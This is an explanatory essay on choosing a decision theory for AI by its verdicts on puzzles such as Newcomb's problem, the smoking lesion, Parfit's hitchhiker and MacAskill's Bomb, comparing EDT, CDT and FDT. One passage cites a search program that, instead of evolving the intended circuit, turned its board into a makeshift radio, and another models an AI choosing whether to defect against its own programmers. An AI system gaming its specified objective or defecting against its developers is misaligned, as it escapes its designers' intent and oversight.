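# Choosing a decision theory for AI by its verdicts on test cases, and when the desired verdicts cannot all be had

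## How test cases are used to choose a decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. A decision theory is a rule that specifies which options are rational in any decision problem. Competing theories agree about nearly all everyday choices, so philosophers, and more recently AI researchers, compare them on invented cases where they disagree, and reject a theory whose answer in some case looks wrong. A verdict is the answer a theory gives in one case, or the answer people want it to give. Sometimes no existing theory gives all the verdicts people want, and in some of those cases there is a proof that no theory could.

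### Decision problems and three rules

In a decision problem, an agent chooses among options without knowing which of several states the world is in. Each combination of an option and a state has an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent values it. (Dollars usually stand in for utility.) The agent also assigns a probability to each state. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

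It is difficult to decide which probability to use when the option and the state of the world are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He is applying dominance, the principle that one should take an option that is better in every state. His reasoning fails because studying changes his chance of passing, so the principle must be restricted to states that the choice cannot influence.

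Three rules matter most in what follows, and all of them tell the agent to maximise expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how good the news would be if it learned that it had chosen option a:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s), summed over the states s

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed whatever the choice cannot influence. In the philosopher David Lewis's version, the agent considers hypotheses k about how the things it cares about do and do not depend causally on its present act. It weights each by its plain probability, which stays the same whichever option is under consideration:

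U(a) = Σ P(k) · u(a, k), summed over the hypotheses k

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the same idea is to maximise E[u | do(a)]. The operation do(a) sets the act to a, disconnects it from its causes, and recomputes only its effects.

Functional decision theory (FDT) comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the safety of advanced AI. It makes the same kind of cut in a different place. The agent intervenes on the output of its own decision procedure and leaves the physical act to follow:

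maximise E[u | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, and x for the agent's observations. The agent imagines the output changing wherever anything computes it, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too, though no signal passes between them. They admit that nobody yet knows how to construct G for this kind of dependence, which is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. FDT is therefore less well defined than its two rivals.

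The three rules agree whenever events correlate with the act only because the act causes them. A test case can therefore distinguish the rules only if the act is a sign of something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought up such a case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing in it if she predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this.

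| | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent following EDT treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent following EDT expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one. An agent following CDT reasons that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't. If p is the probability that it is, one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, so it dominates taking one. An agent following FDT calculates the same values as one following EDT, but for a different reason. It supposes that if its decision procedure had produced a different output,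 the predictor's model of it would have done so too.

EDT recommends taking one box even when the predictor is much less accurate than this. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates that EDT favours one box whenever R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, where R is the predictor's accuracy. This holds for any R above 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6. Someone who would do so, but would take one box at 0.99, is following neither EDT nor CDT.

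One-boxers point out that people like them end up rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. Many add that it may well be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes her prediction, even though taking one box is a mistake once the contents are fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one can always build a problem that rewards a bad rule, such as one where the predictor pays only people who pick the alphabetically first option because it comes first. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she expects an agent to do, however the agent reaches its decision, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

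Yudkowsky and Soares deny that dominance is a neutral principle that could settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem. Taking two boxes is better in every state only if the prediction is held fixed while the act varies, and that is already how CDT compares the alternatives. If the link between act and prediction is held fixed instead, taking one box comes out ahead. A causal decision theorist will reply that holding the prediction fixed is correct because it lies in the past. Even if that is right, the appeal to dominance restates the case for CDT and adds no independent support.

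### The smoking lesion and the copy

If Newcomb's problem were the only test case, a one-boxer could accept EDT. The standard argument against doing so is the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Nearly everyone who has considered the case thinks the agent should smoke, since abstaining does not prevent cancer. CDT also recommends smoking, but EDT, in its simplest form, recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that the agent has the lesion.

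EDT has a well-known defence, which philosophers call the tickle defence. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, an agent who notices the desire already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. However, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the version of EDT this defence yields also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Neal describes a variant that the defence does not seem to cover, in which the lesion affects the rule by which people decide but not their desires, so they feel no craving that would reveal the lesion before they decide.

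In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, two agents who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000; if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction, and Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same. CDT recommends defecting, because the agent's choice cannot causally affect the copy's. EDT recommends cooperating, because cooperating is good evidence that the copy cooperates. FDT also recommends cooperating, because a single procedure determines both choices.

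| Case | EDT (simplest form) | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | abstain | smoke | smoke |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | cooperate | defect | cooperate |

### Striking out theories

Someone who wants to take one box, smoke and cooperate can use the table to eliminate theories. The smoking lesion rules out EDT, and the other two cases rule out CDT, which leaves FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT in much this way. Similarly, *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) argues that EDT gets a medical version of Newcomb's problem wrong, that CDT gets the prisoner's dilemma wrong, and that timeless decision theory, a relative of FDT, gets both right.

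This method can rule out every proposed theory. One contributor to an internet forum holds that an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem, which rules out CDT. The contributor also holds that an agent should pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, a case about paying for a rescue that has already happened. That verdict also rules out CDT, and possibly EDT. The contributor finds it plausible that no theory proposed so far is viable.

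*VDT*, an April Fools' Day 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, is a joke about the same problem. It goes through a series of dilemmas, noting which theory answers each one badly, and then proposes "vibe decision theory", which means describing the situation and the options to Anthropic's language model Claude, asking which action has the best vibes, and taking that action. Claude supposedly gives the reasonable answer every time, after the prompts are adjusted a little.

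The replies took the joke rather seriously. In one of them a reader calls asking Claude a perfectly well-defined decision theory that merely happens to be less simple than the others, and wonders how much anyone should care about simplicity. Another reader of *VDT* answers that people want a formal theory because they suspect that their intuitions are sometimes wrong. A third separates intuitions about what to do in particular cases from intuitions about why, across cases, one should do one thing and not another, and complains that a language model consulted case by case helps only with what to do. (Its answers can also shift with training, as *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports of the model Kimi K2.6.)

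Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors repeatedly say a theory gets a case right without saying what getting it right means. Sjölander cites a defender of CDT who is convinced that it gets Newcomb's problem right, and two critics who say that EDT gets it right and CDT gets it wrong. Sjölander thinks that without an agreed measure of performance, such claims risk being little more than opinion.

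### Why a list of verdicts never contradicts itself

Suppose a designer wants a decision theory that recommends taking one box, smoking and cooperating. The designer could write those three answers in a table, add an arbitrary answer for every other problem, and declare that the rational option is whatever the table gives. By the definition above, the table is a decision theory. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) state formally that, for decisions of any kind, a list pairing each case with one outcome defines a rule, and that anyone who looks up the answers is implicitly following that rule.

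Verdicts on different cases cannot conflict by themselves. Three cases with two options each allow eight possible tables of verdicts, and any list of desired verdicts matches one of them. A short list also settles very little. With ten more two-option cases, 1,024 tables still fit the original three verdicts. Yudkowsky and Soares recognize this, remarking that a person could already outperform both CDT and EDT by switching judiciously between the two. They present their own contribution as a single simple rule that makes the switching unnecessary.

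Desired verdicts on different cases can contradict each other only if something links the cases. A general requirement that links a theory's verdicts in different cases is called a structural condition, and the smoking lesion provides an early example. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper saw that the smoking lesion is Newcomb's problem with the labels changed. The lesion corresponds to the predisposition to take both boxes, smoking to taking both, cancer to the prediction of two boxes, and being alive to the full box. The probabilities, payoffs and causal arrows are the same. One structural condition requires a theory to give matching answers in any two problems that share their options, payoffs, probabilities and causal graph. A theory that meets this condition recommends taking one box if and only if it recommends not smoking. It therefore cannot recommend both taking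 one box and smoking, although the two verdicts are compatible without the condition.

There are three ways to respond if Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem must be treated alike, but one wants to take one box in the first and smoke in the second. A committed evidentialist can give up the second verdict and abstain from smoking. Causal decision theorists give up the first, arguing that abstaining is plainly irrational, so taking one box must be irrational too. Yudkowsky and Soares keep both verdicts and deny that the problems must be treated alike. For them, the problems differ in a respect that a causal graph leaves out, because a predictor models how the agent reasons and a lesion does not.

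A case about information works the same way. Neal discusses a story by the philosopher John Pollock in which a gene inclines people towards taking one box or two, and the predictor bases its prediction on the gene. Pollock holds that an agent who took a genetic test would then take both boxes, whatever the result. It seems to follow that the agent should take both without the test, and should certainly not pay $500 for it. This step relies on the sure-thing principle, which says that if one would prefer an option whichever of the possible facts one learned, one should prefer it before learning which holds. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects the step. The agent's act is a sign of what is in the box before the test but not after it, so Ahmed counts these as different problems that may have different answers. Neal finds it clearly irrational to pay for a test whose result will make no difference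 to what one then does, and that is a serious problem for Ahmed's view. But the problem comes from the principle, since a table of verdicts can consistently list both boxes after either result and one box without a test.

Abramowitz and Mattei also define an "Arrovian impossibility," named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, which occurs when no rule obeys a requirement in every case, although some rule may obey it in each case taken singly. A simple example has two cases and two possible answers. Only a rule that gives answer one in both cases meets the requirement in the first case, and only a rule that gives answer two in both cases meets it in the second. The requirement can therefore be met in either case, but no single rule meets it in both.

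An impossibility theorem proves that no theory meets all of a given set of verdicts and conditions. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argues for an impossibility result with only one, very general condition, that a theory leave its followers at least as well off as every other agent in every fair problem. A characterization result proves exactly which theories or choices meet a given set of conditions. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) recommends looking for results of roughly this sort, which would show that only one family of decision algorithms can have some desirable property.

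The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two uniqueness results in favour of CDT. Bacon showed in 2022 that only CDT maximises the expectation of an option's actual value, and Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents never assign negative value to information either, so such results must depend heavily on which rival theories and definitions their proofs admit. Other conditions are too weak to choose between theories. James Joyce's 1999 representation theorem shows that preferences meeting certain constraints behave like expected-utility maximisation, but it yields either EDT or CDT, depending on how the probabilities in the formula are interpreted.

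### Why designers of AI took up the question

An agent built on a lookup table can be only as good as the table's entries, and somebody has to foresee the cases. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) start from this difficulty in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They argue that good behaviour under test is not enough for high confidence in a system that may meet situations beyond its programmers' experience and imagination. Their example is a search program meant to evolve an oscillating circuit. Running on real hardware, it instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. They say that trusting a powerful system in unforeseen conditions requires understanding why its way of deciding should be expected to work there, which first requires being able to say precisely what the best decision is.

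A decision theory has to specify what would have happened if a program had taken a different action. This is hard when the program and the world are deterministic, because the program will take exactly one action. EDT conditions on the program taking the other action. A sufficiently accurate description of the world gives that action probability zero, so the conditional probability is undefined. CDT needs the action to be a single node in a causal graph, but an accurate description would contain many transistors and no such node.

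Strange test cases also become more realistic when the agent is a program, because a program can meet an exact copy of itself, which people seldom do. Soares and Fallenstein observe that the right advice about a prisoner's dilemma between copies depends on when the designer intervenes. A designer who can rewrite one copy after the copying should make it defect, as CDT says, but one who is writing the program that both copies will run should make it cooperate.

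Cooperating can have the higher average payoff even when the other player is not a perfect copy. Suppose an AI system faces its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy and will do whatever they expect it to do. Mutual cooperation gives each side 2 and mutual defection gives each side 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The AI then gets an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it cooperates and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 if it defects.

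Papers in this literature still use Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a paper about agents that learn by trial and error, presents the problem and comments that CDT and EDT both fail to capture its causal structure.

### Causal details that the stories leave out

The usual version of the problem gives the predictor's accuracy but not her method, so it leaves that causal structure unspecified. Neal argues that the answer depends on the method, and that 57 years of debate have brought no consensus because people have not considered the problem in concrete terms.

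A predictor could feasibly work by sorting people into categories. One who has seen many philosophy graduate students take both boxes can predict that the next one will. Neal simplifies this to an impersonal version with a single category. The same prediction applies to everyone in some population, so the opaque box holds the million for all of them if most would take one box, and for none of them otherwise. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. Someone who feels typical will take their own choice as evidence about the majority, so EDT recommends one box. But one-boxers no longer end up richer, because either everyone finds the million or no one does, and two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more. Neal concludes that taking both boxes is right in this version, and also in the standard problem when the predictor goes by categories.

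Near-perfect accuracy is another matter. Neal thinks it would take a detailed simulation of the agent's deliberation, and on the view that such a simulation is itself conscious, a deliberating agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. Give each possibility a probability of one half. If the agent is the original, taking one box forgoes $1,000. If it is the simulation, "taking" one box puts $1,000,000 in the original's opaque box. The causal advantage of one box is

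½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

and so CDT itself recommends one box. The calculation assumes that the simulation cares what the original receives. An agent that would be indifferent if it were the simulation should, under CDT, take both boxes as before. Neal regards such indifference as bizarre, though the argument does need the assumption, along with a contested view of consciousness. For an AI agent the technology, at least, is no obstacle: Neal points out that a predictor could copy a program and run the copy on a faster machine, though whether humans and programs should then decide alike is a question Neal leaves open.

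The verdict usually attributed to FDT, one-boxing, also becomes doubtful. Yudkowsky and Soares derive it from the premise that the predictor has an accurate model of the agent. A predictor who relies on categories has no such model, and Neal suggests that FDT may then recommend taking both boxes.

Sjölander gets to a similar place by way of equations. Let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the predictor expects both and 0 otherwise. With x in the transparent box and z as the large prize, the agent receives

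U = xA + z(1 − Y)

Sjölander then supplies the missing measure of performance, which is the average payoff if a policy-maker made everyone follow a given decision theory, for instance through education. The comparison assumes that the agents have accurate beliefs and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to favour one box. Δ is the increase in the probability of a two-box prediction when people follow CDT instead of EDT. Switching to CDT gains x and costs zΔ, so CDT does better exactly when Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual sums. If the predictor relies on age, sex and education, changing people's decision theory doesn't change her predictions, so Δ is zero and CDT does better. If she relies on eye movements or neural activity that the theory affects, EDT does better once Δ exceeds a tenth of a percentage point.

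Some of the conflict over Newcomb's problem is therefore only apparent. An agent who takes one box when the predictor simulates them, and both when the predictor consults school records, is answering two different problems. A single theory can give both answers, and according to Neal, CDT does. Other conflicts remain however fully the predictor is described. If the predictor reads faces, and the reading depends on which theory the agent follows, then on Sjölander's measure everyone would be better off trained in EDT, but each person at the boxes would still leave with $1,000 more by taking both. The disagreement here is about what a decision theory is for, and so whether to judge it by the results of having it or by the acts it recommends once the boxes are set.

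## Paying in Parfit's hitchhiker and avoiding the Bomb

Parfit's hitchhiker shows, in its simplest form, the disagreement about what a decision theory is for. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver around is a stranger. Parfit promises the stranger a large reward for a lift, but he can pay it only once he is home. He also supposes that he never does what he believes will be worse for him and that he cannot lie convincingly. Once home he would gain nothing by paying, so he knows that he would break the promise. The stranger can see this too, so Parfit spends the night in the desert. Deciding to keep the promise would get him home, but Parfit says that he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do.

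Yudkowsky and Soares use a version with higher stakes. Their hitchhiker is dying, and the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine once they reach the city. Being left behind is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay after reaching the city. FDT recommends paying, but CDT recommends refusing, because paying no longer brings about anything good. EDT also recommends refusing, because the hitchhiker already knows that the rescue has happened, so paying would be evidence only of losing $1,000.

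The wish to pay conflicts with a principle that sounds almost too obvious to state. The philosopher William MacAskill calls it Guaranteed Payoffs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill says that an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and certain what each option would yield, should take the option with the highest utility. The contradiction takes three lines:

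1. In the city, the hitchhiker knows that the rescue has happened and that paying costs $1,000 and brings no benefit.
2. Refusing therefore has the higher utility, and the hitchhiker is certain of this.
3. By Guaranteed Payoffs the hitchhiker should refuse, so a theory that recommends paying violates the principle.

Guaranteed Payoffs is a structural condition because it links this case to others. A theory that meets it must treat the hitchhiker like someone deciding whether to shred $1,000, since the options and the certain payoffs are the same, however the agent got there. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, also holds in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) and the discussion below it that the circumstances that led to a situation are generally irrelevant to which choice in it is right.

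### Choosing a policy instead of an act

The hitchhiker does pay under a different condition, ex ante optimality. A policy lists what the agent will do after each possible observation. Ex ante optimality requires the agent to follow the policy that had the highest expected utility before it observed anything. If the driver errs 1% of the time in each direction, the two policies are worth:

Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

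Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, has the same structure. It is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 in the other. If the agent does see both boxes full, CDT and EDT recommend taking both, because the agent can already see the million and taking both boxes neither changes whether it is there nor gives evidence about it. An agent following EDT would even pay for a blindfold, which would turn the case back into the ordinary Newcomb's problem. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000.

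Most people who consider the transparent Newcomb problem think it rational to take both boxes, but some philosophers who think so would still pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a mistake to combine these views, because in both problems someone gives the agent a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if they predict that the agent will then give up $1,000. They suspect that the wording influences people, since a hitchhiker who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved their life, while taking both boxes doesn't feel like betraying the predictor.

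In counterfactual mugging, from Nesov (2009), the agent pays without having received anything. A perfectly honest predictor called Omega says that it has tossed a fair coin, that the coin came up tails, and that it would now like $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. The policy of paying is worth

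½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. But the coin did come up tails, and the agent who pays will never see the $10,000. A hitchhiker can at least think of the $1,000 as the price of being alive.

| Case | Value of the policy of giving up the money | Value of the policy of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb | $990,010 | $11,000 |
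| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | $0 |

The figures for the transparent problem assume a predictor with 99% accuracy and an agent who takes both boxes when the large one is empty. In all three cases, ex ante optimality favours giving up the money and Guaranteed Payoffs favours keeping it.

### The Bomb

Someone who likes the verdicts in the table might drop Guaranteed Payoffs and adopt ex ante optimality. MacAskill devised a case to show the drawback of doing so. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right costs $100. Left is free but may contain a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict its choice, and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will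 never meet another predictor. MacAskill says that FDT recommends taking Left, and that this is far less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

The story leaves out what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, and the bomb could only be the result of an error. Taking Right after seeing the bomb would then have no bearing on the prediction, and every theory would recommend it. The theories disagree only if the predictor considered what the agent would do on seeing the bomb or the note.

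Suppose she did, and let D be the amount in dollars that the agent would give up to avoid burning to death. An agent whose policy is to take Left even on seeing a bomb will almost always find no bomb and pay nothing. An agent whose policy is to take Right on seeing a bomb will almost always see one and pay $100. Before the prediction, the policies are worth:

Left: −D × 10⁻²⁴

Right: −$100 (to within a negligible fraction of a cent)

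The Right policy is better only if D is greater than $10²⁶. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as it was for the hitchhiker, the Left policy has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁸.

One reader of MacAskill's critique objects that the case exploits people's known tendency to judge badly when a tiny probability comes with a horrible outcome. The reader suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. That makes the case less alarming, but the conflict remains, because an agent who can see the fine in the Left box and takes Left anyway loses $1,000 when it could have lost $100.

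The calculation that supports paying the driver also supports taking Left. In each case the policy gains something because a predictor responds to it, and loses the cost of the unwelcome act multiplied by the chance of having to perform it:

Hitchhiker: 0.98 × $1,000,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $979,010

Bomb: $100 − D × 10⁻²⁴

The two cases differ in where they put the agent. The hitchhiker is in the city, which people who would pay reach 99 times in 100. In Bomb, the agent sees a bomb that people who would take Left almost never see. Ex ante optimality gives the bomb a weight of 10⁻²⁴ even when it is in the box, while Guaranteed Payoffs gives it a weight of one. Anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶ and wants both to pay the driver and to take Right must therefore reject both conditions.

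They could look for a condition in between. The philosopher David Gauthier tried several, which Parfit (2001) examines in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one reasonably believed, when acquiring it, that it would make one's life go better. This supports paying the driver, but also taking Left. Gauthier then added that one must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition did make one's life better. The revised condition gives the verdicts that many people want in both cases. The hitchhiker should pay, because being trustworthy saved the hitchhiker's life. The disposition to take Left has not benefited the other agent, who now faces a bomb, so that agent need not act on it.

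Parfit objects that a disposition's past benefits can be large. He imagines a man on a desert island who has made himself ignore all threats, which once saved his life, and who now faces a threat that will kill him if he ignores it. On Gauthier's revised view he should still ignore it, because the disposition has done him more good than harm. The same objection applies to the Bomb if a willingness to take Left saved the agent's life earlier. One could instead require that the disposition be useful at the moment of acting. Then the agent may take Right, but the hitchhiker may also keep the money, since his trustworthiness stopped being useful when he reached the city.

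### The case for judging the act

Parfit, MacAskill and Schwarz would all say that refusing to pay is the rational act for the hitchhiker, though they do not deny that it is better to be the kind of person who pays. Parfit says that a self-interested person who could become trustworthy would be irrational not to, but that keeping a promise is still irrational when it leaves the person worse off overall. These claims are consistent because the first is about acquiring a disposition and the second is about acting on it.

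Parfit's best argument that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts is about a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational. While it lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them does no good, since the robber already knows what the drug does. If every act that comes from a useful disposition were rational, burning the manuscripts would be rational too, which it is not.

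MacAskill makes a similar distinction between a criterion of rightness, which settles which acts are right, and a decision procedure, which an agent uses to decide what to do. In chess, for example, the aim is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules of thumb about queens and rooks than by thinking only about checkmate. MacAskill suggests applying CDT to acts, dispositions and rules separately. On this view, which he calls global CDT, the right sort of person to be is one who pays the driver, but the act of paying is still wrong. People say much the same of a loyal friend whose loyalty sometimes leads to foolish choices, so the view is less odd than it first seems.

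Many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay, and a case from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, suggests why. Everyone in the world is asleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only the people she predicts will cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no benefit. If being awake is worth clearly more than a leg, ex ante optimality favours the policy of cutting. The problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, except that the agent loses a leg instead of money and nobody gains from the loss. Bentham's Bulldog finds it crazy to cut off the leg. If readers who would pay the driver agree, their wish to pay probably has more to do with gratitude or fairness than with a general view about policies.

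The agent's utilities can include gratitude. Schwarz would design a successful agent for a world like ours by combining CDT with concern for other people. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, an agent who cares about the copy's prison sentence as much as its own has an ordinary causal reason to cooperate. Similarly, an agent who minds breaking its word by more than $1,000 will pay the driver under CDT. This doesn't violate Guaranteed Payoffs, because the payoffs have changed. Schwarz accepts that such an agent would still take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, but replies that such situations practically never arise. That reply is fair for people but weaker for programs, because others can copy a program and run it in advance.

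### The case for judging by the prior

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on what they call the argument from utility, which philosophers know as "why ain'cha rich?" Suppose that 1,000 people who would pay the driver and 1,000 who would refuse are all stranded in the desert. The driver rescues 990 of the first group and 10 of the second. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be strange for someone to believe that one theory is correct but hope that a beloved daughter follows a different one.

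The critics reply that the result depends on who is counted. Among those who reach the city, people who refuse to pay are $1,000 richer, and among those who see a bomb in Left, people who take Right survive. Schwarz prefers to compare how theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however the problems came about, and on that measure selfish agents following CDT generally do better than selfish agents following FDT. Schwarz admits that this measure cannot be proved correct to someone who rejects it. The same is true of Yudkowsky and Soares's measure. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument shows that CDT does badly by the standard of ex ante optimality. Causal decision theorists already accept this, and the argument gives them no new reason to adopt that standard for acts.

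Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from what CDT itself recommends. An agent that follows CDT and knows in advance that it will face the transparent Newcomb problem would bind itself to leave the $1,000 if it could. They say that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had. Some causal decision theorists answer that rational plans can change with time. Their position is consistent, but it means that an agent following CDT will sometimes pay to stop its later self from following CDT.

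Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, gives the fullest defence of taking Left in a long reply below MacAskill's critique. Demski proposes that an act is correct if it belongs to the policy with the highest expected utility according to the prior, meaning the probabilities that define the problem before the agent observes anything. By that standard, someone who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favour, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. Demski also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. Because MacAskill gives an error rate, his problem also covers the agents who never see a bomb, and Demski counts them too. If MacAskill had specified only that Left kills and Right costs $100, Demski would regard it as a different problem, and FDT would recommend Right.

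Another reader applies the same reasoning to an ordinary bet. A predictor bets two dollars against the agent's one on a fair coin, but if she loses, she pays only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who has lost should walk away if there is no penalty for doing so. The predictor foresees this, so an agent who follows the principle never wins anything. The example matters because it involves only a debt of honour between parties who can predict each other, with no horror or strange machinery.

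Some defenders of FDT instead deny that the agent knows it is about to burn. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues, as Neal does for Newcomb's problem, that the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation, since both see the same note. On this view, Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply, and taking Left in the simulation harms nobody.

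This helps less than it seems to, because only an agent that already expects to take Left can be nearly sure that it is the simulation. If the agent expects to take Right, the simulation and the original both see the note, and the agent should think it about equally likely to be either. An even chance of burning far outweighs an even chance of saving the original $100, so the agent should take Right. A commenter on the post also observes that the predictor could have studied the agent's brain without simulating it. FDT would apparently still recommend Left in that case, so its recommendation does not depend on the agent's doubt about whether it is a simulation.

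### Keeping a commitment

A compromise would accept CDT's verdict on the act and describe the hitchhiker's payment as keeping a commitment. Before meeting any driver or predictor, the agent resolves to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. It pays in the city because it is bound to, though it would rather not. If it can bind itself this way, it behaves as ex ante optimality requires, and nobody has to say that burning to death is rational. The proposal explains why someone might go through with an act they regret having to perform, as people do when they keep a burdensome promise.

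An agent following CDT has a reason to bind itself only if doing so affects later predictions. The predictor in the Bomb is long dead, so a resolution made after her death cannot change what is in the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares note that CDT recommends switching to another theory for future problems of this kind but not for ones already under way. To cover those as well, the agent must resolve to keep whatever commitments would have been good to make before it existed or could make any. CDT gives it no reason to resolve that.

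Parfit also doubts the appeal to commitment. It is plausible for promises, because someone has relied on them, but less convincing when acting on a disposition would be fatal and nobody else has a claim on the agent. In his view, an agent that has bound itself so firmly that it cannot avoid taking Left may escape some blame, but its inability does not make taking Left rational.

### What a builder should choose

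Most of this conflict disappears if the builder of an AI system writes its program before any predictor has examined it. The builder does not know which observations the system will make, so Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply to the builder's choice. Writing the program also causes the predictions, in the sense that CDT requires. A builder following CDT will therefore produce a system that pays the driver, leaves the $1,000 in the transparent boxes and pays Omega, if these are the problems it will face. MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog do not dispute this. They distinguish the question of what to program into an AI from the question of what it is rational to do, and MacAskill expects the answer to the programming question to be messy and to depend on the world and the available computing power.

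Some objections to taking Left are also weaker at this stage. One is that a selfish simulation might not care what happens to the original. A commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that a builder could instead make an AI that cares about how the world goes, whichever copy it is.

But the builder needs a prior, and small changes to it can reverse the answer. Suppose the builder thinks there is a chance δ that the predictor in the Bomb is a fraud who plants a bomb whatever the agent would do. The Left policy then has an expected loss of about δ × D, while the Right policy still costs $100. If losing the system would be as bad as losing $1,000,000, Right is better whenever δ is above one in ten thousand. Few builders could rule out a fraud with more confidence than that. MacAskill's agent has to be certain of an error rate that no one could establish by testing. A system built for realistic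 uncertainty would usually take Right without relying on Guaranteed Payoffs.

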